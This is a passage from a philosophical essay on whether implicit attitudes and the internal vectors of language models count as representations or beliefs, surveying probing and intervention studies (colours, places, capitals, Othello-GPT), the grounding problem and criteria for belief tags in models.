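These studies don't support a single answer. Some implicit reactions change when people reinterpret what they know, which suggests that they involve more than a bare association, but they often change less readily than a belief should. The implications of the correspondence account are also unclear. An association might count as a very simple correspondence if its strength matched how often two things occur together, as a bee's link between yellow and nectar does. But an implicit test measures only a difference in response speed, which many inner structures could produce.

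### Can something without propositional content be a belief?

A bee's link can be a better or worse guide to a garden, but it seems odd to call it true. Likewise, if the typist's finger lands three millimetres from the centre of the A key, her layout is slightly inaccurate but hardly false. Many philosophers hold that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. If they are right, and if implicit attitudes lack propositional contents, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say, it is hard to see how implicit attitudes could be beliefs.

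Inference raises a similar difficulty. Someone who believes that the shop is shut can also wonder whether it is shut, deny it, or think that if it is shut she will go home. It is not obvious how a whole keyboard layout could follow the "if" in such a thought. A typist's brain can use the layout to work out where her finger should go next, but this is much narrower reasoning than Stich had in mind.

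One way out is to identify a proposition with a set of possible worlds, as some philosophers do. A possible world is a complete way that things might have been, so the proposition that snow is white is the set of worlds in which snow is white. The typist's layout then has a propositional content after all, namely the set of worlds in which the keys are within a few millimetres of where the layout puts them. This content is true if the actual world is in the set.

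Hattiangadi and Schoubye say in a footnote that they take propositions to be sets of possible worlds, though they add that nothing in their paper depends on this. This view fits badly with their claim that implicit attitudes lack propositional contents, because anything that can be accurate or inaccurate rules out some possible worlds. They would do better to say that implicit attitudes have propositional contents but represent them without concepts.

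Treating propositions as sets of possible worlds brings back the problem of believing too much. The propositions that 112 isn't divisible by 3 and that 1 + 1 = 2 are both true in every possible world, so they are the same set, and anyone who believes one automatically believes the other. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the possible-worlds view, replies that mathematical beliefs are really about sentences, such as the belief that "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth, but few philosophers have followed him.

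The alternative is to hold that propositions have parts and a structure, as sentences do. The typist's layout might then have no propositional content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could keep their claim, but they would have to explain in what sense the layout is a belief. The first option is clearly better for Sita, because she can be mistaken about what "bat" means, and an account of her implicit beliefs about English has to allow some of them to be false.

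## What correspondences have been found inside language models?

Researchers who have a language model's files can read every number inside it and change any of them while it runs, whereas nobody can record from every neuron in a typist's brain. This access lets researchers look for correspondences between the model's inner units and things, and test whether its processing depends on those correspondences.

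### From text to activation vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. The list for a token after a given layer is an activation vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, describe each revision as an addition:

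$$x_{i+1} = x_i + o_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector so far and $o_i$ is the update. Some updates come from attention, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. Others come from feed-forward networks, which work on one token's vector at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

A language model starts with the same vector for "London" whether the sentence is about Ontario or the Thames. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words, and the two vectors grow more different from layer to layer. The vehicle of the representation is therefore a pattern that the model produces anew each time, like the hidden-unit patterns in the network that Ramsey, Stich and Garon trained.

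A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 dimensions. A direction in that space can serve as an inner unit, even though it involves many of the model's artificial neurons. For example, the vectors for northern cities might lie further along some direction than those for southern cities.

### What probes and interventions can show

To find such a direction, researchers save the vectors for thousands of examples and fit a linear probe, which predicts a property, such as latitude, from a weighted sum of the numbers in each vector. If the probe also predicts well for examples it wasn't fitted to, the vectors carry information about the property.

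That doesn't show that the model uses the information. A probe with thousands of adjustable weights may combine numbers the model never combines. A flexible enough probe raises Newman's problem again, since some key will match almost any set of distinct states to almost anything. Researchers therefore check whether the probe does much worse on an untrained network, or after they shuffle the right answers.

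In an intervention, researchers change a vector partway through the model and let the remaining layers run. The simplest method adds a multiple of the direction that the probe found:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

If editing the vector along that direction changes the output as a change in the property would, later processing depends on that direction. This test resembles using light to activate a mouse's place cells. But a large edit can also damage the vector, so an intervention that produces a particular new answer is better evidence than one that only makes the model fail.

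### Colours

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested whether three models trained only on text represent colour names in a way that matches how people perceive colours. They took the 18 most common names from a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. For each model, they compared the similarities among the vectors for these names with the similarities among the colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space whose distances reflect how different two colours look to people.

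They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones. When the colour names appeared in uniform sentences such as "the skirt is violet", the best layer of one model, BERT, scored 0.24. At that score, if we pick a colour and ask which of two others is more like it, the vectors and the colour space agree about 62 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The match disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

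A linear probe did much better, explaining about 75 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did after shuffling. However, a probe on simple counts of which words occur near each colour name scored 70 to 72. Much of the structure must therefore be available in patterns of word use, and these results don't settle whether the vectors stand for colours or only for those patterns. Abdou and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors, so their study shows a correspondence but not that the models use it.

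### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from the Llama-2 models. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. They did the same for places within the United States and New York City, and fitted probes for the dates of deaths, artworks and news headlines.

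They worried that the map might be in the probe and not in the model. Suppose a model has one direction for "in Japan" and another for "in Brazil", but no directions for coordinates. A probe could learn to match each country's direction to that country's latitude, and would then put every city near the middle of its country. So they also fitted probes with all the places in one country left out, then tested them on those places.

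The table gives results for the largest model. An item's error is the share of other items that the probe places closer to that item's true position than it places the item itself, so chance is 0.5.

| Items | Variation explained | Error, ordinary test | Error, group left out | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 91% | 0.071 | 0.164 | Country |
| US places | 86% | 0.121 | 0.188 | State |
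| New York City places | 36% | 0.262 | 0.433 | Borough |
| Deaths of historical figures | 84% | 0.115 | 0.119 | Century |
| Songs, films and books | 89% | 0.105 | 0.122 | Decade |
| News headlines | 75% | 0.182 | 0.200 | Year |

Leaving a country out of the probe's training data more than doubles the error, but the probe still tends to place that country in the right direction from the others, though at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location, and say the model might instead represent a hierarchy of regions. The evidence for a timeline is stronger, since leaving out a whole century makes almost no difference. In New York, the probe does little better than chance on a borough left out of its training data, which looks more like a set of separate local representations than a single map of the city.

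They also intervened on a single neuron whose activity correlated with release dates in the smallest Llama-2 model. They gave the model the name of a song, film or book followed by "was written in 19", and held the neuron's activity at different levels, which changed the decade the model predicted. For comparison, they repeated this with nine other neurons in the same layer.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tested whether models use coordinates. They adjusted the vectors for city names in a smaller model, GPT-Neo, until a probe read off a position closer to the true one, or further from it. The model then had to complete a sentence saying which country the city was in. Moving the vectors towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but moving them away cut it to nearly zero.

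Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so better coordinates could not help much. That may be right, but the collapse could also mean that the adjustment damaged the vectors in other ways. In a related test, they trained a separate classifier to predict a city's country from the model's last layer. Random changes to the vectors did not affect its accuracy, which counts against general damage. They also moved Tokyo's vector towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its score for Japan fell, but not by enough to change its answer. The coordinates evidently affect the scores, but Tokyo's vector must also contain a good deal of other information that links it to Japan.

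A later experiment moved objects instead of cities. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a three-dimensional space inside a model that matches the positions of objects in a scene. It reports 600 attempts to change the model's answers by shifting objects within this space. All 300 attempts to move an object above, below or to the left of another succeeded, as did 79 of 100 for "right" and 62 of 100 for "in front", but only 5 of 100 for "behind".

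"In front" and "behind" are opposite directions along one axis, so a model that used a single spatial layout to answer should handle both about equally well. The experiment shows that the model's answers depend on parts of this structure, but it is poor evidence for one coherent map. Perhaps the model handles some spatial words separately, or the researchers' depth axis differed slightly from the one the model uses.

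### From a country to its capital

Some correspondences concern a relation between two things, such as a country and its capital. Merullo and colleagues studied this relation in GPT2-Medium, a very small model by today's standards. After each layer, they applied the model's last step, which converts a vector into a word, to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. When they asked for the capital of Poland, the most likely word was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19.

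The model thus seems to first bring up the country and then move from the country to its capital. To test this, Merullo and colleagues copied the update that had turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". They then gave the model a meaningless repeating list of words in which "China" would come next. When they replaced the model's feed-forward updates in the last six layers with the copied update, the model produced "Beijing".

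The copied update worked only some of the time. Across the world's capitals, it raised the right city from about tenth place to about third on average and made it the top-ranked word in 21 per cent of cases. In about 37 per cent, it had no real effect. Occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had only weak associations for countries that rarely appeared in its training data.

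If the same update takes every country to its capital, the vectors have a regular structure:

$$v(\text{Warsaw}) - v(\text{Poland}) \approx v(\text{Beijing}) - v(\text{China})$$

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether the model's processing is sensitive to this relation, as Shea's theory requires. Williams tentatively suggests that the model may compute the step from "France" to "Paris" in its example and then apply the same step to "Poland". The experiment shows that adding a certain vector tends to turn countries into capitals, but a layer can add that vector without comparing any two other vectors, so the experiment doesn't establish Williams's suggestion.

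### A board the model never saw

The clearest interventions come from a model trained on a board game rather than ordinary language. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only sequences of square labels, without the board or the rules.

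Othello-GPT's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. It can't simply have memorised games, because a version trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on games that began with that move. Li and colleagues fitted probes to find out whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time. A more flexible, nonlinear probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network.

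Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why the linear probes had failed. The network's vectors mark discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A disc that stays black therefore changes category at every move. Linear probes fitted for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

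They also changed single squares in 1,000 positions by adding the relevant direction to the network's vectors, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the intervention, the network made an average of 2.7 errors per position because it was still predicting moves for the original board. With the intervention, the average was 0.1, and for interventions that erased a disc it was 0.02.

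Turning over one disc on the inner board changes which moves are legal on other squares, and the network's predictions changed to match. The method works even for boards that no legal game could produce. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats such interventions as confirming that the inner board has a causal role.

The network seems to combine a coherent inner board with some shortcuts. If it always worked out the board before the legal moves, the whole board should be readable from an earlier layer than the moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found that the moves were readable from an earlier layer than the whole board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. But altering the inner board still changed the predictions correctly in late positions,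 with about 0.11 errors.

These results don't depend on one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy using a method that needs no labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

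### Do models converge on one structure?

If different models develop similar internal structures, the world itself may be the cause. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared language models with vision models using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, it found the other pictures whose vectors were nearest in the vision model, and the captions whose vectors were nearest to that picture's caption in the language model. It then counted how many of those captions belonged to the neighbouring pictures. Language models that were better at predicting text had more neighbours in common with vision models.

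The highest score was 0.16, where 1 would be complete agreement. Each item has ten neighbours, and the two models share fewer than two of them on average. With about a thousand items to choose from, two unrelated models would share only about 0.1 neighbours per item, so the agreement is far above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

Huh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn to place things close together when they occur together more often than chance would predict. In the ideal case, the similarity of $a$ and $b$ is, up to a constant,

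$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If every event had exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared either, pictures would occur together exactly as often as their descriptions. Networks trained on either would then learn the same similarities between events. For colours, Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement from how often colours occur together in images as from colour words in text.

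"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" acknowledges that pictures and text don't match one-to-one. It is hard to see what picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example. In keeping with the theory, more detailed captions increased the agreement between models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence between models is an artifact of their size. Many measures compare the whole pattern of similarities, including how far apart distant items are. On these measures, two models with unrelated vectors can score well above zero, and the score rises with the number of dimensions in the vectors. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 80-layer models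 have 6,400, so larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which picture and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers. They counted only agreement beyond what shuffled data would usually produce. Before the correction, scores on a common measure of overall structure correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards, the correlation fell to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85.

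Huh and colleagues' central measurement still holds because they relied mainly on shared neighbours, but it supports a weaker claim. As models become more capable, they become more alike in which things they represent as close together, but not in the distances between those things. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise argue that the hypothesis requires a much stronger kind of agreement than its evidence supports. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging on.

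Landau and Keren object that even perfect agreement between models wouldn't settle what the models represent. Two models could both place whales among the fish, and a measure of agreement would count this in favour of convergence. The measure can't distinguish representing whales wrongly from correctly representing something else, such as which words tend to occur together. Landau and Keren think a stronger case would have to identify the particular vehicles in each model and show how these contribute to the model's success or failure at a task.

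This seems right. The claim that models share a structure is still interesting, because it makes the match unlikely to be a coincidence. But similar training data could explain the match as well as a shared reality could, and comparing models doesn't show how any of them uses the structure.

### Which correspondences does the processing depend on?

The evidence on colours and on convergence between models shows only correspondence. The interventions on dates, coordinates and capitals also show that processing depends on the vectors, although the coordinates are only one of several influences and the copied update for capitals often fails.

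Othello-GPT is the strongest case, and it closely fits Hattiangadi and Schoubye's formulation. Each square on the board has a set of directions, and the position of the network's vector along them depends on whether the square is empty, held by the player to move, or held by the opponent. When researchers change that position, the network's predictions change to match the altered board.

It is less clear that the network exploits relations among its units, as Shea's account of structural representation requires. Its predictions reflect which squares lie in a line, but this information may be built into how the layers combine the directions, as Fodor suggested rules of inference could be built into a system. To test this, researchers would have to change the relations between the directions for different squares, just as a test in rats would have to change the links between place cells.

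## Can training on text give those units content about the world?

A language model's vectors for cities roughly match the cities' locations, even though a model trained only on text has encountered only their names. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) gives the best-known reason to doubt that such vectors are about cities.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself, with replies much like those the other would have sent. If a message mentions coconuts, the octopus replies sensibly, but it has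 never come across a coconut and has no way to connect the signal with the fruit.

Bender and Koller's thesis, which *Triangles, Justice, and AI* quotes, was that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They were asking whether language models understand English, but Williams points out that the example raises a similar problem for inner representations. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

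- A model trained only on text has access only to the forms of words and the statistical patterns among them.
- An inner state can be about something outside language only if the system is suitably connected to that thing.
- Access to forms and patterns provides no such connection.
- So none of the model's inner states are about anything outside language.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to give itself away, for example when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that language models often answer such questions plausibly. In their version, the castaways might never notice the switch, but the octopus's messages still seem to mean nothing apart from what the castaways read into them. Plausible answers alone therefore don't refute Bender and Koller's argument.

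The most doubtful premise is that forms and patterns provide no suitable connection to the world. Text might connect a model to the world through the people who wrote it, or the structure of the model's vectors might match the structure of the world in a way that gives the vectors content. Williams explores the second possibility.

### A match with the world or with words?

A model's vectors could match the world as a by-product of matching the statistics of text. Writers use "navy" and "turquoise" in similar contexts partly because the colours are alike, so the statistics of colour words roughly match the colours. Vectors that match these statistics will roughly match the colours too, even if nothing the model does depends on the colours. The match could also be a coincidence, but a by-product is harder to rule out because it will appear reliably across models.

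Williams adapts two tests from Shea to identify which correspondence a model exploits. Causal sensitivity requires later processing to depend on the relation among the inner units. Success relevance requires the model's success to depend on how closely that relation matches the relation among the things they correspond to.

The copied update that turned countries into capitals is relevant to causal sensitivity, but Williams warns against generalising from it. A model could depend on vector addition without depending on the distances between vectors, or on whether one region of the space lies inside another. Researchers would have to test each relation separately.

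Success relevance matters because a relation that affects processing can still match something irrelevant, but it raises the octopus problem again. A text-only model takes in and produces only text, so it isn't obvious how a city's real location or a country's real capital could affect whether the model succeeds. The answer depends on the model's task.

### When the capital moves

When a model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", we can say it is answering a question about Poland or predicting the next word. Normally "Warsaw" succeeds as both. Williams separates the two by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. Hardly anyone hears the news at first, so most people keep writing "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the model.

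| Task | "Warsaw" after the move | "Kraków" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Poland | Failure | Success |
| Predict what people write | Success | Failure |

To decide which task a model has, Williams looks at its training, much as Shea looks at the history that stabilised an animal's behaviour. Developers first train a language model to predict text, by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss:

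$$L = -\log P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

Suppose 95 of every 100 passages continue the sentence with "Warsaw" and 5 with "Kraków", and treat each name as one token. A model that gives these names probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of about 0.20, using natural logarithms. A model that swaps the probabilities has an average loss of about 2.85. Training therefore favours "Warsaw", even if all 95 passages are out of date.

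Developers then train many models further on human feedback. Usually, reviewers compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. If the reviewers prefer true answers, an answer's falsity can cause training to make the model less likely to give it. Williams concludes that a model trained only on prediction has the task of producing probable text, while feedback can give a model the task of producing true answers. On this view, answering "Warsaw" would be a success for the prediction-only model but a failure for the chatbot.

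However, feedback can be wrong. A reviewer who hasn't heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw", and training won't correct the mistake. A critic could say the chatbot's task is only to please its reviewers. Cojocariu maintains in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that the grounding problem remains unsolved, and this dependence on reviewers is one reason to agree.

The objection has some force, but the reward still depends on more than word statistics. Reviewers prefer "Warsaw" because they think it is the capital, and they think so because it was the capital until recently. Their opinion is about Poland, so the reward depends on Poland through that opinion. It remains unclear whether the chatbot's task is to name the capital or the city that reviewers believe is the capital.

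### Strengthening one correspondence at a time

Knowing a model's overall task isn't enough to tell what its inner units represent. A model trained only to predict text might identify a country's true capital along the way. If a passage seems to be written by someone bad at geography, the model could start from the true capital and then shift its prediction towards a likely mistake. It might equally rely on word statistics throughout.

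Williams proposes testing this with cases in which the facts and the word statistics differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust the vectors in one layer to fit the real capitals more closely and, separately, to fit the word statistics more closely. The adjustment that helped the model more would indicate which correspondence it exploits.

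For a model trained only to predict text, helping means giving higher probabilities to the words people actually write, while for a model trained on feedback about truth, it means giving more true answers.

Chen and colleagues' experiment with city coordinates was a partial test. They scored their models on true answers, although neither model had been trained on human feedback. They also changed only the match with real coordinates, not the match with word statistics, so their results can't show which of the two matters more.

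Strengthening a match may also improve a model's score without showing that the model was already using the match. Suppose a chatbot relies on word statistics and says that Australia's capital is Sydney. Adjusting its vectors to fit the real capitals might make it answer "Canberra", but that would show only that a match with the capitals is useful. Weakening an existing match seems more informative, and Williams expects this to harm performance most when the match is the one the model uses.

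### The vector grounding problem

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning that didn't depend on the people interpreting them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about a language model's vectors and call it the vector grounding problem.

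Researchers use "grounding" in several senses. It can mean linking the word "dog" to a picture of a dog, to other words such as "pet", to another speaker's use of "dog", or to an entry in a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that each of these links connects one representation to another, so none explains how any of the representations is about dogs. Explaining that requires what they call referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it represents.

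The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for a state to have content about the world. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Text-only models can meet the information condition through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because others have told us about it. A language model would get its information in the same way, from what people have written. Williams doubts that words carry enough information of this kind, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. This matters less for facts such as which city is the capital of Poland, since a text can carry information about that wherever its author is. But people also see and handle many of the things they talk about,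 while a text-only model depends on people's reports for everything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument for the selection condition resembles Williams's. They argue that when developers train a model to give accurate answers, the states that survive training do so partly because they carry information about the world. They limit this claim to subjects on which the training emphasised accuracy. If no reviewer compared answers about capitals, it is unclear whether the vectors for Poland and Warsaw acquired the function of carrying such information.

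Grindrod objected in 2024 that prediction training already makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if feedback training, a fairly marginal procedure, made the difference between having content and having none. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't settle whether its inner states have content, since a simple animal's states can have content and a complex system can produce impressive outputs without any.

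### Could prediction be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that prediction training can sometimes give a model's internal states functions that concern the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so it is efficient for a model to represent the situations. Suppose there are 200 countries and 1,000 ways to phrase a sentence about a country's capital. A model would need 200,000 entries to memorise every sentence, but only 1,200 to store the 200 country-capital pairs and the 1,000 phrasings separately.

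This explains why a model would separate the pairings from the phrasings, but it doesn't show that a pairing is between a country and a city rather than between two words. If Poland moved its capital, the most compact summary of what people had written would still pair "Poland" with "Warsaw".

They think the argument is most plausible in domains with strict rules, and their main example is Othello-GPT. The moves in an Othello game completely determine the board, so a correct record of the moves can't become outdated, as texts about Poland can. This makes it easy to see why tracking the board would help with prediction. But it also means Othello has no equivalent of the Kraków case, in which the facts change and the text stays the same.

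Because functions depend on history, identical networks can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that receives only prediction training but, by coincidence, ends up with the same weights as a chatbot that also received feedback. The two would behave identically, but the first model's states would lack any content that the chatbot's states get from feedback.

This resembles the Swampman problem, but it is more awkward here because researchers hope to learn what a network represents by examining it, and the weights could not reveal the difference. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) challenges accounts that rely on this kind of history.

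### Representing text instead of the world

Teleosemantics doesn't always lead to content about the world. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies teleosemantics to an algorithm that assigns vectors to words. His version, like Millikan's, emphasises the consumer of a representation. Umeå University's summary of a talk on this work, under the same title, identifies the algorithm as Tomáš Mikolov's 2013 Word2Vec.

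Mallory argues that the vectors describe facts about the contexts in which words appear. In one form of Word2Vec, the algorithm uses a word's vector to predict nearby words, then adjusts the vector to improve the prediction. A good vector for "Poland" predicts the words that occur near "Poland" in the texts. If Poland moved its capital but the texts didn't change, the vector would predict those words just as well.

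Mallory also classifies the vectors as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's term for representations that describe and direct at once. A vervet's leopard call, for example, both indicates a leopard and prompts listeners to climb a tree. A word vector describes the word's contexts and presumably also directs the algorithm's predictions.

The vectors also have structure, since differences between them correspond to differences in what they represent. In an early language model that Williams describes, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave roughly the vector for "queen". If Mallory's account applies here too, the vectors track differences in how people use the words, so they may not be about kings and queens.

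This is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, because Word2Vec receives no feedback about truth. Language models also process their word vectors through many more layers. Mallory argues in *Representation in LLMs* that a neural network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. A chatbot's initial word vectors might therefore describe contexts, while its later vectors represent something else.

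Drawing on theories of how scientific models represent their targets, Ruyant (2025) argues in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers construct, not the structure of a language or, directly, the world. People mostly use the model to generate fictitious members of that class, which can take on a real role when someone adopts them. For example, a chatbot's letter of resignation is only an imaginary letter until someone signs and sends it.

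Ruyant's conclusion is about the model as a whole, so it doesn't settle what the units inside it represent. A novelist writing about fictional events may still draw on an accurate mental map of London.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by exploiting text that people have already connected to the world. They compare two sets of propositions for a person in a situation $h$. One set, $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$, contains what the person would take from the model's output. The other, $P_{\text{human}}(h)$, contains what an ideal reader could take from reliable human texts. The model is free of hallucination in that situation if

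$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

By this standard, a model that answers "Warsaw" isn't hallucinating if otherwise reliable texts still support that answer, even though it is false. The standard is useful for judging how well models convey what people have written. But a model could meet it perfectly whether its vectors were about Poland or only about the word "Poland".

### Images, robots and code

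Models that work only with text are now an extreme case. Current systems also take images, search the web, run programs and sometimes control robots, so the octopus thought experiment no longer describes their situation well.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for content about the world. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match pictures with captions, so its training may have selected only for whatever helps with matching. Similarly, a language model doesn't gain new content merely because a separate controller turns its output into a robot's movements.

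Training that connects perception, action and results makes more difference. In a post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, body positions and movements together. At least some of these systems' inner states persist because they help a robot achieve a particular result. If a state helps a robot arm reach a cup only when that state matches the cup's position, it passes the test of success relevance much more directly than any vector for Poland does.

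Running code can provide a similar standard. If developers reward a model when its program passes a test, the reward depends on what the program does, not on whether a reviewer likes it. But a tool that a model first uses after training doesn't change what training selected for.

Such systems also make it harder to say what has the content. It might be the language model, a planning module, or the whole system with its memory and tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's training is so unlike a human life that what the model represents may not match human concepts. If so, a probe for latitude could work well even if "latitude" were only our nearest word for what the model represents.

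### Content without correction

A text-only model may have states about Poland's capital but no way to find out if they are wrong. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, doesn't dispute that language models can have content, but argues that having it doesn't guarantee the ability to detect and repair new errors.

Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". This sentence might come from a calibrated laboratory test, in which case the laboratory can find a mistake by checking its records and reference standards. A text-only model might produce the same sentence because such figures are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same truth conditions in both cases, but the model has no comparable way to find an error.

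Reynolds calls an output answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch with them can affect what the system produces or accepts. A model can inherit some answerability from its training text, because people checked and corrected much of what they wrote. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. Live answerability requires a current way for new mismatches to affect the output. If Poland moved its capital after training ended, the move could not affect a text-only model's output unless someone mentioned it in a prompt.

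A web search could lead the system to correct its mistake, but only if the search finds a page about Kraków that is sufficiently independent of the texts that caused the mistake. The system must then work out that its own answer is out of date, rather than that the page is a hoax, and improve the answer.

Different aids should therefore help with different errors. Asking a model the same question many times and choosing the most common answer may remove inconsistencies, but it won't reveal that the capital has moved. Retrieving documents should help when they contain the missing information, and running code should help when an error makes the program fail. Reynolds offers these as predictions to test, and says it would count against the account if an aid helped indiscriminately across tasks.

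This ability to correct errors resembles Gładziejewski's condition that errors be detectable. The typist's corrections eventually change her inner layout. A chatbot that finds the news about Kraków can correct its answer, but searching doesn't change its weights. In a new conversation without a search, it may answer "Warsaw" again.

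## Do language models have implicit beliefs?

A language model has to encode much the same information about penguins and flying to process "Penguins can fly" as it does to process "Penguins cannot fly". Vectors that correspond to penguins therefore don't show which sentence the model accepts, if it accepts either. A person who understands both sentences also represents both, but believes only one. If a model has beliefs, something further must distinguish what it treats as true from what it merely represents.

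Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for this difference inside the model. They have in mind an internal tag that marks a claim as true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and that helps determine the model's output. They look inside because the usual ways of measuring people's beliefs work badly on models. An economist can ask someone to choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, and the choice shows which the person thinks is more likely. But a language model can't receive the dollar and may not care about money.

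### What a tag for truth would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for such a tag: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A tag can meet each of these to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy is a requirement even though beliefs can be false, because one reason to credit a model with beliefs is to explain why it performs so well. If its tags were mostly wrong and this didn't hurt its performance, something else would have to explain its success. The tag should therefore be right about settled matters that the model has had every chance to learn, such as the capital of France, but it needn't be right about free will or next year's economy.

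On settled matters, however, many other properties coincide with truth. For example, a tag for "most Westerners accept this" would also mark the statement that Paris is the capital of France.

Coherence requires the tags to fit together. If the model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same tag, because otherwise we couldn't say what it believes about the cup. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd. Coherence alone isn't enough, because the sentences that are true in a consistent novel are coherent too.

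Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the tag work for cities, numbers, plants and every other subject. This is partly for a practical reason, since a uniform tag would let us find out what a model believes on subjects where we don't know the answer ourselves. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model could track the truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity seems the least important criterion for implicit belief, because we don't expect a typist to store her knowledge of the keyboard in the same format as her memory of her friends' faces.

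The use criterion requires the tag to affect the model's output as a belief would. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers edit its vectors so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" counts as false, it should recommend the newspaper. Such tests are harder to design than tests of an inner Othello board because no belief is tied to one particular output. For example, a liar and an honest speaker benefit equally from true beliefs but say different things.

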